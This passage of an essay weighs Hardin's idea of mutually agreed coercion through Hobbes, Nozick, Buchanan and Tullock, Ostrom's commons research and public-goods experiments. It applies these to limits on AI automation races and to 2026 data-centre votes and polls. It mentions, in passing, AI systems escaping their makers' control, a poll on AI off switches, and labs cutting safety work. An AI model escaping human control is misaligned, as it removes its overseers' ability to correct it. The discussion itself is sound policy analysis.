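Each party to a mutually agreed rule loses some liberty through its own promise and gains some through everyone else's. Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments and saw law and liberty as opposites. He also saw that when other people give up the right to get in someone's way, that person meets fewer impediments.

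In the seven-firm example, a law that caps automation at 35% takes away each firm's option to go to 65%. The most a firm could earn from that option is 0.106, if the other six hold back. But without a law they don't hold back, and the firm earns 0.016, compared with 0.061 under the cap. The cap removes an option but leaves the firm better able to get what it wants, which is profit. Frank makes the same point in a passage of *The Darwin Economy*, reprinted by Farnam Street, that compares helmet rules with arms control. He wrote that of course a treaty stops its signatories from choosing how much to spend on bombs, because they signed it for that purpose.

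This shows how a rule can leave those it binds freer in one good sense of the word. But an option that the rule removes may be worthless today and valuable later. Hobbes's people never have this problem, because peace is always better for them than war, whereas firms under an automation cap could. Suppose AI became so easy to install that the constant k, which measures the difficulty of integration, fell from 1 to 0.35. All seven firms would then do best by automating everything, for a gain of 0.175 each, and the 35% cap would hold them at 0.101. The cap, which used to raise each firm's gain by 0.045, would now lower it by 0.074.

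### A useful rule may still wrong someone

The fifth step is the weakest. Hobbes held that an act does not injure a man if it follows his own will, "signified to the doer", though silence or conduct could be enough to signify it. The fifth step does not require any such sign. It treats having a reason to want a limit as if it were agreement, so officials could force people for the people's own benefit without asking them. Hobbes himself accepted weak forms of agreement, since he thought that a prisoner who promises a ransom out of fear owes the money.

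The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known libertarian answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He attacked a principle of fairness, drawn from Herbert Hart and John Rawls, which holds that people who limit their own liberty in a just scheme that benefits everyone have a right to the same restraint from anyone who has enjoyed the benefits. Nozick imagined that 364 neighbours start a public address system and assign each adult, including you, one day a year to run it. You have sometimes opened your window to enjoy the music, and after 138 days your turn comes. He thought you plainly had no duty to take it, because you might prefer to have neither the music nor the lost day.

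Nozick thought the principle would still be wrong if it required the benefits to exceed the cost. You might gain only a little from a scheme that others value highly, or you might refuse to join because you want to press for a different one. He compared enforcement to throwing books into people's houses and then taking money for them. He also denied that people acquire new rights by forming a group, so if none of the nine insurers may force the tenth to keep its checkers, the nine together may not do so either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he still held in his last book that a society may use force only to make people respect one another's negative rights, meaning rights against interference.

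The objection is stronger against some limits on AI than others. Nozick allowed people to stop acts that threaten their rights, and he wanted those who benefit from pollution to compensate its victims. An insurer whose software refuses valid claims is breaking its contracts, and a law to prevent that is very different from billing people for music they did not request. The seven firms complain only that layoffs at other firms reduce their sales, and on a view like Nozick's nobody has a right to customers. He could accept a rule that protects claimants and reject an identically worded rule that protects profits.

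He also thought that people sometimes deserve compensation for a ban. If the law stops an epileptic from driving, the people it makes safer should help pay for taxis. A manufacturer that has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones is owed nothing. A large insurer that must keep its human checkers is like the manufacturer and has little claim to compensation. A rural clinic has a better claim if it can only afford to offer scans read by AI and would have to stop offering them if the law required a specialist.

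The argument also depends on why an insurer refuses the rule. It doesn't work against an insurer that would rather race than have every insurer restrained, because that insurer has no reason to want the rule. But an insurer that wants the other nine bound and itself left free does want restraint, and refuses only because it hopes to free-ride. A fine takes away an advantage that depends on the others' sacrifice. That insurer can complain that it wasn't consulted, but it can hardly claim that the rule defeats its purposes.

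A reviewer of Frank's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found his argument about hockey helmets convincing because players who dislike a league's rules can play elsewhere. An insurer, by contrast, can escape a national law only by leaving the country's market. Frank also believes that a steep tax on high spending would require no real sacrifice from the rich, since they would keep their relative positions. The reviewer proposed testing this by letting only the rich vote on the tax. A similar vote among firms that say they would slow down automation if everyone had to would show whether they want the rule, but not whether anyone else should want it.

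### Population control as a test

Hardin was writing about births, and he believed that people left free to choose would have too many children. Two large countries soon restricted births by force. Their policies tested both his diagnosis and his remedy, although neither country was carrying out his plan or had obtained the agreement he asked for.

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended democratic rights. Her government set sterilisation targets for each state. According to the Indian Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), which uses figures from the official inquiry of 1977–78, doctors sterilised 2.62 million people in the first year against a target of 2.49 million, and 8.13 million in the second against a target of 4.26 million. Officials in Delhi reported 138,517 sterilisations against a target of 29,000. The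 inquiry received 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people, and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. A member of parliament had asked the ministry how many of the operations were forced, but it gave only combined totals, which don't show how many people were willing.

Gandhi held an election in 1977 and lost heavily. The use of force had discredited the voluntary sterilisation programme along with the compulsory one. Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* recounts that under the next government, voluntary sterilisations fell to about 500,000 a year and politicians became afraid to touch family planning.

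China's case is harder to judge, because force did reduce births there. Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, report that the average number of children per woman fell from about six in 1970 to under three in 1978, before the one-child policy began in 1980. The 1970s campaign was also coercive, so this fall doesn't show that persuasion was enough, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, describe how local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles, harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they had abortions, and threatened to deny extra children the registration they needed for rations and school.

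Estimates differ on how much of the fall the campaign caused. Guo and colleagues cite one of about half and a newer one of about 30%. *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, attributes 38% of the decline to the one-child policy itself and the rest to education, urbanisation and the cost of raising children.

Birth rates also fell in countries that did not limit births by law. By United Nations estimates, women in Thailand had about 5.6 children each in 1970 and 2.1 in 1990. In Brazil the rate fell from about 5 in 1970 to below 2 by 2010. India's rate is now about 2, which *A population control policy stuck in the past*, a Gulf News commentary, credits mainly to social and economic progress, not mass sterilisation. Hardin may have been right that there was a commons, since parents do not bear the whole burden of another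 child, but he was wrong that they would go on having large families if nobody stopped them. Couples wanted fewer children as women gained schooling and contraception and more of their children survived.

Hardin's defenders can fairly point out that he asked for agreement, which the Indian and Chinese governments did not obtain. The people those governments forced would have had good reason to refuse. But consent would not have made Hardin's diagnosis correct. If a free majority in Thailand had voted for compulsory limits on births in 1970, it would have bound itself and the minority to solve a problem that was already passing. Frank, following John Stuart Mill, accepts limits on a person's freedom only if no less intrusive way exists to prevent undue harm to others. Compulsory limits fail that test because schools and clinics were less intrusive and worked.

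China's limit also proved hard to lift. The country's leaders adopted the one-child rule after missile scientists presented computer projections in 1979 that overwhelmed the more cautious views of social scientists. In the 1990s censuses and surveys found very few births, which could have shown that the limit was no longer needed. But most experts assumed that parents were hiding children to escape the penalties, so officials went on using an estimate of 1.8 children per woman. The true figure was below 1.5 by the end of the decade, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the error delayed the end of the policy by more than ten years.

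Fear of a rebound in births caused further delay. One influential forecast was that births would peak at almost 50 million a year if the government allowed every couple two children from 2012. The government allowed this from 2016, and births reached about 18 million, then fell below 8 million in 2025. People who grew up as only children now want small families, and the government pays parents a subsidy for each young child.

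### The same questions about AI

Hardin's diagnosis of overpopulation looked at least as firm in 1968 as the diagnosis of an AI race does now. Population control is therefore a warning about this kind of reasoning, even though requiring a company to keep its checkers is not comparable to the forced sterilisation of poor people in India.

That diagnosis is fairly strong where buyers cannot see the harm, as with an insurer's wrongful refusals, because competition then rewards the firm that does the harm cheaply. Even there, the evidence that rivals drive the loss of oversight is thin, since the pressure in He and colleagues' study came from managers. The claim that firms automate too many jobs is weaker still, because in the layoff model it depends on how much of their income displaced workers recover. Like the missile scientists' projections, such models give exact answers from guessed inputs.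 They help show which facts matter, but writing 35% into law would be a misuse of one.

Any limit also has drawbacks, and they may fall on people who did not agree to it. If the ten insurers race, they save 10 million a year between them and lose 30 million, so a limit would gain them 20 million and all ten would vote for it. But if customers value getting their money in minutes at 25 million a year, the limit causes a net loss of 5 million. If racing also costs wrongly refused claimants 10 million, the limit is worth having again, by 5 million. Nobody has measured what fast payment is worth to customers, or what wrongful refusals cost claimants, in any real trade. A hockey helmet rule doesn't have this problem, because helmets take nothing from the spectators.

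The case for leaving AI to competition goes beyond cheap insurance. Competing firms try different things, and comparing them shows which human checks are worth paying for. If the law makes every insurer keep forty checkers, nobody will find out whether twenty would catch the same mistakes. Rules also tend to favor established firms, which can afford to comply. And delay harms people who are easy to overlook, such as a patient who waits weeks for a specialist to read a scan that software could have read the same day. Someone persuaded by these arguments can accept that races to automate exist and still think that most of them do more good than harm.

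That is probably right for much ordinary automation, where mistakes come to light quickly, fall on customers who can leave, and can be corrected by the firm. It is a much poorer guide where the harm falls on outsiders or cannot be undone. If frontier labs cut safety work to stay ahead, as in the Armstrong model, the result may be a disaster that leaves nobody a chance to learn from it. Between those extremes, the population case is a reason to try milder means before a cap. Governments could make insurers liable for wrongful refusals, or require them to publish how many refusals they later reverse. Either measure might end the race without anyone having to decide how many checkers are enough.

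Limiting automation too late and limiting it unnecessarily could both be hard to undo. Checkers' skills are hard to rebuild once a trade has lost them, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But China's experience with birth limits is a reason to doubt that an unnecessary limit would be easy to lift. Firms that face fines for automated decisions will disguise them, just as parents hid births. If the race then ends and inspectors find little automation, they may wrongly conclude that firms are hiding it. Inspectors and people who earn a living as checkers would also have an interest in keeping the rule.

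Legislators could reduce that danger by appointing a body with no part in enforcement to measure the harm, and by letting the rule lapse after a few years unless they vote to renew it. But a firm that expects the rule to lapse has little reason to train new checkers, and may keep only a token staff until then.

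## Whose agreement is needed

A parliament could end the insurers' race by law even if all ten insurers opposed it, but Hardin also wanted a majority of the people affected to agree. His essay doesn't explain why a majority is enough, who counts as affected, or why people who voted against a limit should obey it. Economists and philosophers have answered these questions in several ways, and their answers differ on who should get a vote on a given rule.

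### Everyone, or almost everyone

If everyone bound by a rule has agreed to it, none of them can complain of being forced. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell defended a similar test in 1896. He wanted parliaments to vote on each spending plan together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to adopt the plan only with almost unanimous support. If a plan is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost leaves everybody better off. If nobody can find one, the plan may not be worth having. For a race to automate, this would mean voting on a limit on automation and on who pays for it as one package.

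Requiring everyone to agree encourages holdouts. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, pointed out that when a decision needs everybody's vote, each voter has a monopoly on something essential. An agreement to keep the checkers would be worth 2 million a year to each of the ten insurers. If all ten must agree, any one of them can refuse until the other nine offer it most of their combined gain of 18 million. Buchanan and Tullock thought that agreement would then be almost impossible in a group of any size. If nine votes are enough, a holdout has much less power, because the other nine can go ahead without it. Its mistakes will cost them 0.3 million each, far less than the 2 million each would lose in a general race.

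Unanimity also protects only the people who have a vote. If wrongful refusals hurt claimants but didn't damage the trade, all ten insurers might agree to dismiss every checker.

### The cheapest voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock compared voting rules by their drawbacks for someone who must decide, before any particular issue comes up, how many members of a group have to agree before it can act. One drawback is the harm this person can expect from decisions that go against them. This harm is greatest when any single member can act for everyone. In a town where anybody could order repairs to their own street at public expense, each resident would order too many, because the others would pay most of the bill. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero when decisions must be unanimous.

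The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It starts low, because a member who asks for too much can be replaced by another, and it climbs steeply near unanimity, when every member becomes a possible holdout. The best voting rule is the one at which the two costs add up to the least. With invented figures for the ten insurers, in millions a year for each insurer, the sums might look like this:

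| Insurers who must agree | Expected harm from being outvoted | Cost of bargaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Here the total cost is lowest when eight insurers must agree. The race costs each insurer 2 million a year, so deciding together helps only if the rule requires six, seven or eight votes. With five, the insurers could expect to lose more from one another's votes than from the race. With nine or ten, bargaining would cost more than they stood to gain.

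This reasoning does not favour a bare majority. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51% of voters to 49%, and they expected people to demand near unanimity when a decision could take away their property. If being outvoted did three times as much harm as in the table, even the eight-vote rule would cost 2.1 million, and every insurer would prefer the race. An insurer that expects its rivals to write rules that cripple it can therefore reasonably oppose collective decisions, even if it dislikes the race. Requiring any limit to apply equally to all insurers would reduce that fear and, with it, the number of votes needed.

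Buchanan and Tullock's model assumes that voters don't know which side they will be on in later votes. They admitted that it has little relevance where one lasting coalition has a clear advantage over the rest. Votes on limits for frontier labs are close to that case, because the labs know they would be subject to the limits and nearly all other voters know they never will be. A law requiring human checks in insurance, banking and medicine together would fit the model better, because the owner of an insurer is also a patient and a borrower. Buchanan and Tullock also assumed that everyone agrees on the voting rules, but no country has reached such agreement.

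### Why the outvoted should obey

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the part of *Leviathan* about how states are founded, Hobbes gave two reasons why dissenters must accept the majority's decision. A man who voluntarily joins an assembly has tacitly promised to accept what its majority decides, so he breaks his word if he later protests. Even a man who never joined must submit or "be left in the condition of war he was in before", in which anyone may destroy him without injustice.

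The argument from joining works for an insurer that enters a trade body, votes on its code and loses. It works less well for a company that was already in business when the legislature took up the question. The argument from war is a threat, and it is weaker against firms than against Hobbes's men, who were always worse off outside the state. If nine insurers keep their checkers, the tenth gains 0.7 million by staying outside the agreement and nothing by joining. The others would have to make staying out worse than joining, for instance by having the government refuse the tenth a licence.

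Another answer is that the outvoted would have agreed under fairer conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, replied in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, no court should make the owner sell it at that price on Wednesday. By the same reasoning, a frontier lab has not agreed to a pacing agreement just because it would have signed one before it took the lead.

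Dworkin still saw a use for such thought experiments. In another of his examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to cancel the hand, and the other, who is winning, refuses. The winner would surely have agreed to cancel if asked before the game, but the reason to cancel is that it is so plainly fair that only somebody with money at stake would object. A rule on AI could be justified in the same way if only the current leader opposed it. Its supporters would have to show that it is fair, and could not claim that the leader had consented.

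The principle of fair play, which Herbert Hart set out in 1955 and Nozick attacked, does not require consent, real or imagined. Nozick's public address system is a good objection to it where people merely receive the benefit. Rawls later limited Hart's duty to share in the restraint to people who have willingly accepted the benefits of a just arrangement. An insurer does more than merely receive a benefit if it dismisses its checkers and then advertises to customers who trust insurance because its nine rivals are careful.

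But the duty of fair play is owed to those who hold back, so the nine insurers can appeal to it against the tenth. Claimants and voters have given up nothing, so they need a different argument, such as that the insurer is harming them.

### Binding oneself and binding others

American voters have restricted part of the AI industry by majority vote. On 3 November 2026, ten states held 41 local ballots on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters chose restriction in all but one. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and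 Piqua banned all data centres.

Not all of the votes had legal force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the measures, lists advisory questions alongside the bans, power caps and zoning referendums. The binding results were coercion that a majority had agreed to, but they were hardly mutual, because few of the voters had any plans to build a data centre. They restricted somebody else's business, whereas a driver who votes for Hardin's parking meters will have to pay to use them.

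The voters gave up property tax revenue and some jobs, and a ban also stops residents from selling their own land to a data centre developer. Towns may also be racing each other. If a developer turned away by one town builds in the next, the first town loses the tax revenue but may still see its electricity bills rise, because the two share a grid. If towns asked for a state law to stop this, that law would be much closer to mutual coercion than each town's separate ban.

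None of this makes the bans illegitimate. A town may forbid a factory to poison its river even if none of the voters owns a factory. The harm justifies such a law, so it can't be defended by telling the factory owner that they would want it too. The developers can fairly ask whether the harm is real and whether a milder measure would prevent it.

Buchanan and Tullock discussed a similar case. Under many zoning laws, an owner who wants to put land to a new use needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours, because the change could cause them large losses. Neighbours can claim this protection against a data centre if the land is zoned for farming, but the owner can claim the same protection if the land was already open to industry and the town tries to restrict it. The model doesn't determine who has the better claim, because that depends on the rights each had to begin with.

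The results are also poor evidence of support for slower AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger over utility bills and pollution, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concerns about land use and local control. A voter with those concerns might accept the same computers somewhere else.

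### People who are not in the race

Under Hardin's test, claimants, dismissed workers and other citizens have a say, and they usually far outnumber the owners of firms. They bind themselves only to the extent that they share the cost. Suppose a law gave every claimant the right to have a person review a refused claim, and this added 2% to premiums. Policyholders who knew about the increase and still voted for the law would be accepting a limit on themselves by giving up cheaper insurance. If they voted for it expecting the insurers to pay, they would be binding only the insurers, and might change their minds when their premiums rose.

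People abroad have an interest but no vote. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published by Safe AI Campaign, a group that campaigns for such regulation, reported that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast. Australians can elect a government that restricts the use of American models in Australia, but they have no vote on how fast American labs develop them. Limits can also hurt foreigners. If American law slowed the development of software that reads medical scans, a patient in a country with few specialists might lose more than any American would. A treaty would give foreigners some representation through their governments, though it would poorly represent people whose governments ignore them.

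People not yet born cannot agree to anything, so Dworkin's objection is strongest in their case. Saying that they would consent only means that the rule is good for them, and it is easy to guess wrong. They might suffer if people lose the skill to check AI systems or if a race between labs ends in disaster, but also if a limit delays a cure. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who reviews public bodies' decisions and makes recommendations but cannot veto anything. A commissioner can make sure that legislators hear an argument on behalf of the unborn, but this does not amount to their agreement.

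### How much support there is

American surveys in 2026 found broad support for limits on AI. Three come from established polling organisations: AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

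| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
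| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree |

Support for human control is just as broad. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Human control could mean having a person review every insurance claim, or only preventing AI systems from escaping their makers. A Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 people recruited online asked about something closer to the insurers' case. According to the Daily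 Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Want More AI Regulations*, over 70% wanted the right to deal with a human being instead of AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings.

However, people's answers depend on the alternative they are offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. A ballot that offers only a ban or the status quo may make a ban look more popular than it is.

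Supporters of limits also want other things. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China in AI was important, though the pollsters did not ask them to rank that against safety (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that 1,502 registered voters put AI last among 13 issues, although the group that commissioned the poll was campaigning on AI. Legislators may therefore face little punishment for ignoring the majority.

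Support that survives counterarguments is better evidence of considered agreement than a quick yes or no. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with arguments for and against requiring AI that makes life-changing decisions, in areas such as hiring and health care, to pass a government test. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including that too much caution would hurt innovation, but majorities still favoured the rules. The survey took place a year before the events of 2026, however.

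The surveys are good evidence that the public would accept limits on AI companies, but not that the companies would agree to limits on themselves. They also help explain why the charge that labs are writing their own rules is so damaging, since 74% of the adults Quinnipiac polled had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But the questions in the table mention no drawback except slower development, and respondents weren't asked whether they would pay higher premiums to keep an insurer's checkers.

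### What dissenters are owed

A government that binds people against their will can compensate those who lose as a result. Suppose nine insurers would each gain 2 million a year from a limit on automation, and a tenth, which competes only on price, would lose 3 million. The nine could each pay it a third of a million and still gain about 1.7 million. This combination of a limit and compensation is Wicksell's package. If the gainers could not afford to compensate the losers, counting claimants and customers as well as insurers, the limit would probably cost more than it was worth.

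The tenth insurer has an incentive to claim that it would lose 10 million, whether or not it would. A government can guard against this by basing payments on something it can check, such as a firm's size before anybody proposed the rule. Some firms should not be compensated for their losses. An insurer that made money by refusing valid claims was never entitled to that income, and compensating the insurer would make the public pay for something it was already owed. A rural clinic that can only afford scans read by AI has a much better claim to compensation, and a grant to pay for a specialist would help its patients more than cash.

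An expiry date gives the losing side another chance, because the law needs a new majority to continue, whereas opponents of a permanent law need a majority to repeal it. The vote on renewal also includes people who were too young to vote the first time. But expiry favors the rule's opponents, who win if legislators do nothing. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. For limits on frontier labs, where a lapse of a few months could do lasting damage, a compulsory review would be safer than automatic expiry. Legislators could vote on renewing the insurers' rule three years before it lapsed, so that firms would know whether it was worth training new checkers.

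Rights of appeal help firms that a general rule treats badly in ways the legislators did not foresee. Someone other than the inspectors should hear the appeal, and the people an exemption would expose to harm should be able to oppose it. Only a limited number of appeals can succeed, since in the seven-firm example a third exemption would make the cap useless to the firms still under it. Even with two exemptions, each exempt firm would earn about 0.091 per task-position, almost three times as much as a firm under the cap, so firms that could easily afford to comply would also have good reason to apply.

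## What shared resources and experiments show about agreed enforcement

Hobbes thought that promises bind people only when some power can punish them for breaking their word, and Hardin's remedies were mostly laws and taxes. Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying fishers, farmers and herders who set their own limits and enforced them on one another. Firms in a race to automate might be able to do the same, and a rule might work better if the firms it applies to had chosen it.

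### A pasture with rules

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its households own their fields and hay meadows but share the high pasture where their cows spend the summer. This pasture is much like Hardin's, but its grass has lasted for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) explains why, drawing on the anthropologist Robert Netting's study of the village in the early 1970s.

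In 1483 the villagers of Törbel signed articles that set up an association to regulate the alp, the forests and the waste land. A stranger who bought a field in the village got no right to the alp, because existing members decided whom to admit. A regulation of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting cows, and nobody had to estimate how much grass the alp would grow, since the village's supply of hay limited the herd.

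A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check. The citizens who own cattle meet once a year to discuss the rules and elect officials. They owe work on the paths and huts in proportion to the cows they send, and divide the summer's cheese in the same way. The canton's irrigation channels had similar rules. According to Global Geneva's *Törbel*, people along a channel could take water in return for a few days' maintenance a year, with substantial penalties for breaking the rules. Valais still had more than 200 working channels at the start of the twentieth century.

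Hardin's herdsman adds a cow because nobody has the right to stop him, but in the Swiss village of Törbel somebody did have that right, usually a neighbour. Ostrom therefore corrected Hardin more on who can enforce a limit than on whether limits need enforcing. Törbel is a fairly good example of mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon, because the people who voted on the rule also paid the fines. But they protected the alpine pasture partly by excluding outsiders, who had no vote.

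Many commons have been ruined by overuse, as Hardin expected. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, reviewed three decades of field research and found some tragedies, some successes and many cases in between.

### The eight principles

Ostrom compared commons that had lasted with others that had failed, and found no set of rules that all the lasting ones shared. She proposed eight more general features, which she called design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested them against 91 later studies. The review drew 77 cases from these studies and recorded whether each community had looked after its resource over the long term and which principles it met. It also split three of the principles in two. The counts below leave out cases where the original study's information was missing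 or unclear.

| Principle | Successes among cases that met it | Successes among cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The limits suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. People benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help to change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
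| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small groups operate within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

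Every principle was associated with success, though the evidence for the eighth was weaker than for the rest. The most striking row is about whom the monitors answer to, as two forests in Nepal illustrate. In one, households hired two guards, paid them out of their own contributions and checked their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over them, and people were cutting too much by the end of the study. The second forest also broke principle 2a, because the municipality had banned all harvesting, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always gathered. Few people obeyed the ban. A law that required a human check on every automated decision, however trivial, might also be widely disobeyed.

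These are associations, and the cause could run either way. An Indian study of 95 community forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Conversely, people who already get on well may both write good rules and look after their forest. Some critics think this is the real explanation, and that the common feature of Ostrom's successful villages was their members' vulnerability to one another.

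Two other points in the review matter more for AI. Several studies reported that shared management weakened as a community's ties to outside markets grew, partly because people depended less on the resource and so had less to lose. Cox and colleagues looked only at communities, so they left open whether the principles work on a larger scale, though they thought some plausibly would, such as proportional costs and benefits and ways to settle disputes.

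### Fines need an agreement behind them

Field studies cannot easily show whether agreeing to a rule makes villagers keep it, because they may have agreed to it only because they would have kept it anyway. Experimenters can test whether agreement has this effect by giving similar groups different rules.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of eight people a shared resource to manage on computers. In the main version, each player had 25 tokens a round to split between a safe investment and a common one, whose return fell as the group put more into it. With no way to talk, the groups earned 21% of the most they could have made from the common investment. The experimenters then varied what players could do:

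| What players could do | Share of the maximum they earned, after paying for any fees and fines |
|---|---|
| Nothing but invest | 21% |
| Pay to fine one another, without talking | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines that the experimenters imposed | 67% |
| Talk once, then choose to have a system of fines | 90% |

Fines alone made people invest more carefully, but the groups spent so much on punishing one another that they ended up poorer than if they had done nothing. Talking alone more than doubled what people earned. This contrasts with Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words, to which the paper's title alludes. Fines also helped a good deal once the players had agreed what they were for and had chosen to have them.

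In a later experiment that Ostrom helped to run, players steered figures around a screen to harvest tokens in real time. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news release, reports that talking did more than penalties, which did not improve the harvest unless players could also talk. That fits the first experiment, though students who can meet and talk have much less at stake than companies do.

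### Choosing to live under a penalty

In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006, 84 players chose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Everyone got 20 units of money and could keep them or pay them into a common pot that benefited all members of the group equally. One group had no penalties. In the other, after seeing what each member had paid, a player could spend 1 unit to take 3 from somebody else or to give somebody 1. Gürerk (2007) reports the experiment in detail in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*.

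In the first round, only 37% chose the group with penalties. Its members contributed an average of 12.7 units, against 7.3 in the other group, but they punished one another so heavily that they earned less, 38.1 against 44.4. Early cooperation depended mostly on a minority. At least 15% of all players both contributed heavily and paid to punish those who didn't. Because they persisted, from the fifth round on, people who contributed heavily under the threat of penalties earned more than free riders in the other group, and players began to switch. By the last round, 93% were in the group with penalties, where they contributed 19.4 of their 20 units and hardly anyone needed punishing. The few people left in the other group contributed nothing.

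An industry's first reaction to a binding rule may therefore be a poor guide to what it would choose after experience with one. When Gürerk also told new players how earlier sessions had gone, they were more willing to join the penalty group and wasted less on punishment. Newer work supports the general pattern, though less strongly. In *When to Leave Carrots for Sticks*, Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch (2020) let players move continuously between a group with rewards and a group with penalties. Most started with rewards, and a substantial number later moved to the penalty group, even though it was less profitable.

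Players' preferences also depended on whether they could first agree on what counted as fair. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), players who could choose between several systems universally rejected one in which members punished one another without any chance to agree on a standard. They preferred either to punish one another after a chance to set one or to elect a judge who did all the punishing.

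Gürerk's result does not fully apply to insurers. Each group in the experiment had its own pot, so free riders in the group without penalties could not draw on the other group's contributions. An insurer that stays outside an agreement to keep human checkers sells to the same customers as the insurers inside it, which is why such agreements lose business to outsiders. Firms would choose to join an agreement with penalties only if its members had something outsiders could not share, such as a certificate that customers recognised and would pay for.

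### What a vote adds

Hardin wanted people to agree to the limits placed on them. It is hard to tell from ordinary life whether their agreement also makes the limits work better. Indian farmers break fewer irrigation rules when they wrote the rules themselves, but perhaps only farmers who already tend to follow rules write their own.

In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman put 276 students into groups of four to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, pairing them at random within their group each round. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40. A player who defected on a cooperator got 60 and left the other with 10. By the tenth round only 7% were cooperating. Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. In some groups the computer decided at random whether to impose the fine, regardless of the vote, and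 told the players so.

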